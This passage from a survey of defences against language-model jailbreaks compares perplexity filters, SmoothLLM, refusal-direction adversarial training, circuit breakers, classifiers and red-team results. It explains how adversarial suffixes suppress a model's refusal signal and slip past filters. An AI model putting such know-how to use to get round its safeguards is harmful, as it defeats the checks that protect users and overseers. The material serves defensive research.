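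Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, blocked any prompt with a higher perplexity than the highest among AdvBench's plain requests. On five open chat models, at most 1% of requests with GCG suffixes got through. Readable text in a long prompt can hide a suffix by lowering the average perplexity, so they also tried a version that scores ten tokens at a time. The first filter blocked 6% of ordinary instructions and the second blocked 9%, which the team considered too many for a filter used alone.

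A perplexity filter blocks text that is hard to predict, but a readable jailbreak is about as predictable as any other English. A threshold low enough to catch it would also block much of what ordinary users type. The filter worked against GCG in 2023 because GCG could rarely find suffixes that were both fluent and effective, though Jain and colleagues warned that better search methods might. Jailbreaks written by language models, such as PAIR's, are readable from the start. The filter's early success is therefore weak evidence about why models are vulnerable.

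### Altering the input

Jain and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the model received it. The attack's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests with no suffix. The quality of Vicuna's answers to ordinary requests fell by about 10%. Paraphrasing barely helped on Alpaca-7B, because that model answered 95% of harmful requests even without a suffix.

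Paraphrasing usually deletes the suffix, so it can't show which of the suffix's properties mattered. Retokenisation is more informative because it keeps every character and changes only how the text is split into tokens, for example by splitting "studying" into "study" and "ing". This cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but didn't help on Falcon. Much of the effect can survive a change of tokens, as it can when attacks transfer between models with different tokenisers.

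Changing the characters does more damage. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that some kinds of random change to 10% of a suffix's characters cut its success rate on Vicuna and Llama-2 to below 1%. Their defence makes several copies of a prompt, alters random characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. If each copy independently defeats the attack with probability $\alpha$, the probability that at least half of $N$ copies do so is

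$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, five copies give 94% protection and eleven give 99%. But with eleven copies, the model must run eleven times for each question, each time on text full of typing errors. Robey and colleagues call the loss in ordinary performance modest but not negligible, whereas *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls the trade-off unfavourable and proposes altering the prompt in ways that preserve its meaning.

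Adversarial suffixes are fragile, much like the image "bugs" that stopped working after a slight crop or rotation. However, changing one character can replace a token with several unrelated ones, so even a suffix that carried a real feature might lose that feature.

### Learning to refuse without the refusal signal

The most direct way to train against suffixes is to generate them during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. R2D2 does this with GCG, which requires thousands of extra runs of the model per training step. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) proposed imitating a suffix's effect inside the model instead.

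They first tested whether that effect was the right one to imitate. They took successful attacks by GCG and three other methods on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, and reset the refusal score to its average for the same harmful requests without an attack. This stopped nearly all the attacks without reducing the quality of the replies. The reset restored roughly what the attack had removed and no more, so the result is strong evidence that these attacks depend on lowering the refusal score.

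Their training method, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction from the model's activations during some of its training on harmful requests, and the model learns to refuse all the same. Training changes the activations, so the software recalculates the direction every four steps. Nothing is removed when the finished model is in use. For comparison, the team also trained models on the same examples without removing the direction. These are the attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three judges:

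| Model | GCG: original | GCG: ordinary refusal training | GCG: ReFAT | Direction removed: original | Direction removed: ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.1 | 28.3 | 13.3 | 53.3 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.5 | 57.5 | 16.6 | 85.6 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 61.4 | 54.7 | 11.6 | 92.8 | 18.8 |

Ordinary refusal training hardly changed GCG's success rate, so the improvement came from training with the refusal signal removed. Scores on MMLU changed by less than one percentage point. XSTest measures needless refusals using harmless requests that sound risky. Mistral answered 88.4% of them after ReFAT, down from 92.4%, but ordinary refusal training had the same effect. R2D2 lowered the figure to 80.0%.

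These results support the refusal-signal account but do not rule out other explanations. Another method in the same comparison disturbs the vectors that represent the input tokens and does not use the refusal direction. It reduced GCG's success rate on Llama-3 to 11.8%, slightly lower than ReFAT did.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, combined removal of the refusal direction with the idea of shallow safety training. Their method, DeepRefusal, removes the direction at random layers and tokens, and also trains the model to refuse after a harmful answer has already begun. They varied how often the direction was removed, from never (0) to always (1), and tested Llama-3-8B:

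| Removal setting | GCG success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 2% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 49.5% |

More removal made the model better at resisting suffixes but also more likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded sensitive. Xie and colleagues chose 0.5 because needless refusals rose steeply above that level, with almost no further gain in safety. When they kept the removal but left out the harmful openings, GCG's success rate rose back to 50%. Neither part was enough alone, which suggests that a weak refusal signal and shallow training both contribute to the vulnerability. The GCG tests used at most 100 requests, so small differences in the table mean little.

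### Disturbing or rerouting the activations

Latent adversarial training doesn't specify which direction an attack will use. In the version by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, an optimiser searches for the small change $\delta$ to the activations at the prompt's tokens that makes a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$ most likely. The model then learns to give a refusal $y$ despite that change:

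$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^{*}),\, y\big), \qquad \delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\leq\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ stands for the layers before the change, $g_\theta$ stands for the layers after it, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. The search takes little compute because activations, unlike tokens, can change gradually.

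Combined with refusal training and similar changes to the input vectors, the method cut GCG's success on Llama-3-8B from 19.7% to 0.9%. Refusal training alone cut it to 3.9%, unlike in Yu and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that this version trained the model away from harmful answers as well as towards refusals.

When Xie and colleagues tested a Llama-3 model with latent adversarial training, GCG suffixes worked 2% of the time, but removing the refusal direction still worked 91% of the time. A model can therefore resist suffixes while its refusals still depend on a single direction that can be removed. If suffixes act through that direction, the training must have made the direction harder for text to suppress.

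Circuit breakers work on the harmful answer instead of the refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, a team led by the first author of the 2023 suffix paper, trained models on harmful and harmless text using two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\, \cos(\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}, \mathbf{h}_{\text{old}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = \|\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{old}}\|$$

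The vectors $\mathbf{h}_{\text{old}}$ and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}$ are the activations for the same text before and after training. The first loss pushes activations for harmful text to right angles with the originals, and the second keeps activations for other text in place. If a bread recipe had an activation of (6, 2) in the model that refuses baking questions, training might move it to (−2, 6). The later layers could then no longer use it to continue the recipe, and the output would typically become incoherent.

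This approach does not require knowing how a suffix breaks refusal, because any successful attack must lead the model to produce harmful text. It cut GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5% on Llama-3-8B and from 88.7% to 11.2% on Mistral-7B.

The four papers all report results for Llama-3-8B. MT-Bench, in the table below, rates the quality of conversations out of ten:

| Defence | GCG before | GCG after | Usefulness | Needless refusals |
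|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | 27.1% | 13.3% | MMLU 65.9 to 65.2 | 2.8% to 2.4% |
| Latent adversarial training, combined version | 19.7% | 0.9% | MMLU 63.8 to 61.3 | 0% to 0.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 44.5% | 2.5% | MT-Bench 8.05 to 8.00 | 2.2% to 6.2% |
| DeepRefusal | 24.0% | 2.0% | MT-Bench 6.89 to 5.94 | 28.5% after training |

The papers report success rates from 20% to 45% for the same attack on the same undefended model, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences. The rates of needless refusal also come from four different sets of requests. DeepRefusal's 28.5% is for requests chosen because they sound dangerous, while the circuit breakers' 6.2% is for real conversations with chatbots.

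Some newer training methods also make refusal less dependent on one direction. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains a model against a classifier that reads its activations. Removing the refusal direction from this model changed its StrongREJECT score on plain harmful requests by at most 0.07, but raised the standard Llama-3-8B's score from 0.09 to 0.76. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* traces the direction in a small OLMo model largely to training on the first token of each refusal, which would explain why varying how refusals begin reduces the dependence. Both results concern removing the direction, so they don't show that the models would resist adversarial suffixes.

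At least one defence of this kind, hijacking suppression, needs no training. It reduces a suffix's contributions to the template tokens while the model is running.

### Safeguards outside the model

Angell and colleagues argue that their findings on shared representations favour safeguards outside the model. In their view, strengthening refusals in a model's weights can't stop an attacker who develops jailbreaks on a distilled substitute, because the weakness lies in representations the two models share. A separate classifier can check the finished text, and developers can audit or replace the classifier without retraining the main model. With this check in place, the main model no longer has to balance helpfulness against caution in every answer.

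However, a classifier is also a model, usually trained on much the same data as the model it guards and sometimes built from the same base model. Suppose a suffix gets past a model's refusals 20% of the time and past a classifier 5% of the time. If the two fail independently, the attack gets past both 1% of the time. If the classifier fails only on prompts where the model also fails, the attack gets past both 5% of the time. Shared representations could push the true rate towards 5%.

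A classifier that reads only the model's answer has an advantage against these attacks, because the adversarial suffix is in the prompt and the attack is useful only if the answer contains harmful material. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system with one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, and reports that the output classifier mitigates GCG. Anthropic trained both classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

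Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this arrangement with a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, since some answers look harmful only in context. To save computation, the final system first screens every conversation with a linear probe, which scores the guarded model's own activations $\mathbf{a}$ along a learned direction $\mathbf{w}$:

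$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{a} + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Only suspicious conversations go to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first generation, and used about a fortieth as much computation as the single large classifier.

Paid testers spent over 1,700 hours looking for a jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons of mass destruction, and none succeeded. This is a stricter result than a low average success rate, but it doesn't prove that no such jailbreak exists. The paid testers had also failed to find one for an intermediate version of the system, but outside experts later succeeded, with substantial effort and automated tools. The tests also weren't specific to suffixes.

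The probe is partly an internal safeguard and partly an external one, since it reads the guarded model's activations. It works, which suggests that those activations still carry signs of harm when refusal has failed. The circuit-breaker paper has more direct evidence on adversarial suffixes. When Zou, Phan and colleagues used a linear probe to monitor every token of Llama-3-8B's answers, GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 11.6%. This fits the finding that, in some jailbroken models, the harmfulness and refusal signals return once the model has begun a harmful answer.

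### Using transfer for defence

If a jailbreak made for one model often works on others, a small model can help detect attacks on a large one. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safeguard in which a model with about 130 million parameters writes 20 draft answers to each prompt. Llama Guard 2 checks the drafts, and if it judges more than three to be unsafe, the prompt never reaches the main model. The jailbreak doesn't have to work reliably on the small model, because harmless prompts almost never lead to an unsafe draft.

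The main models were Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium. The best version reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with running Llama Guard on the prompt alone. The reduction was 57% for GCG but under 8% for AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks. The check took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds, while waiting for Qwen's full answer and then checking it took over five minutes. Both methods correctly passed 98% of harmless prompts, compared with 88% for a perplexity filter. Those prompts were ordinary writing and reasoning tasks, so the 98% figure is weak evidence of how the methods handle harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

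Cai and colleagues attribute the warning signal to transfer, but a simpler explanation may be that the draft models would respond to the harmful request with unsafe drafts even without the suffix, since models this small have weak safety training, if any. The safeguard would then work just as well, but its success would not be evidence of shared weaknesses. Running the same requests through the draft models without suffixes would help to settle this.

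### How far to trust a reported success rate

Defences have often proved less robust than reported when researchers designed attacks specifically for them, and *Claudini* showed that AI agents can now do some of that design work. Good behaviour on plain requests is also a poor guide to jailbreak resistance, as Llama-2 and its imitation showed. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats ordinary safety and jailbreak resistance as separate properties.

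A defence's measured success also depends on how it is tested. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that the choice of judge changes how much improvement a defence appears to bring. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that the success rate of a fixed attack can rise or fall substantially with the context a model is already working in, and that most studies test attacks without any such context.

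Tests of commercial systems show uneven progress. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every system it had tested was still vulnerable. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, according to Computer Weekly. In August 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the latter two, an expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many as a random search, so a low count can also mean that the testers didn't know where to look.
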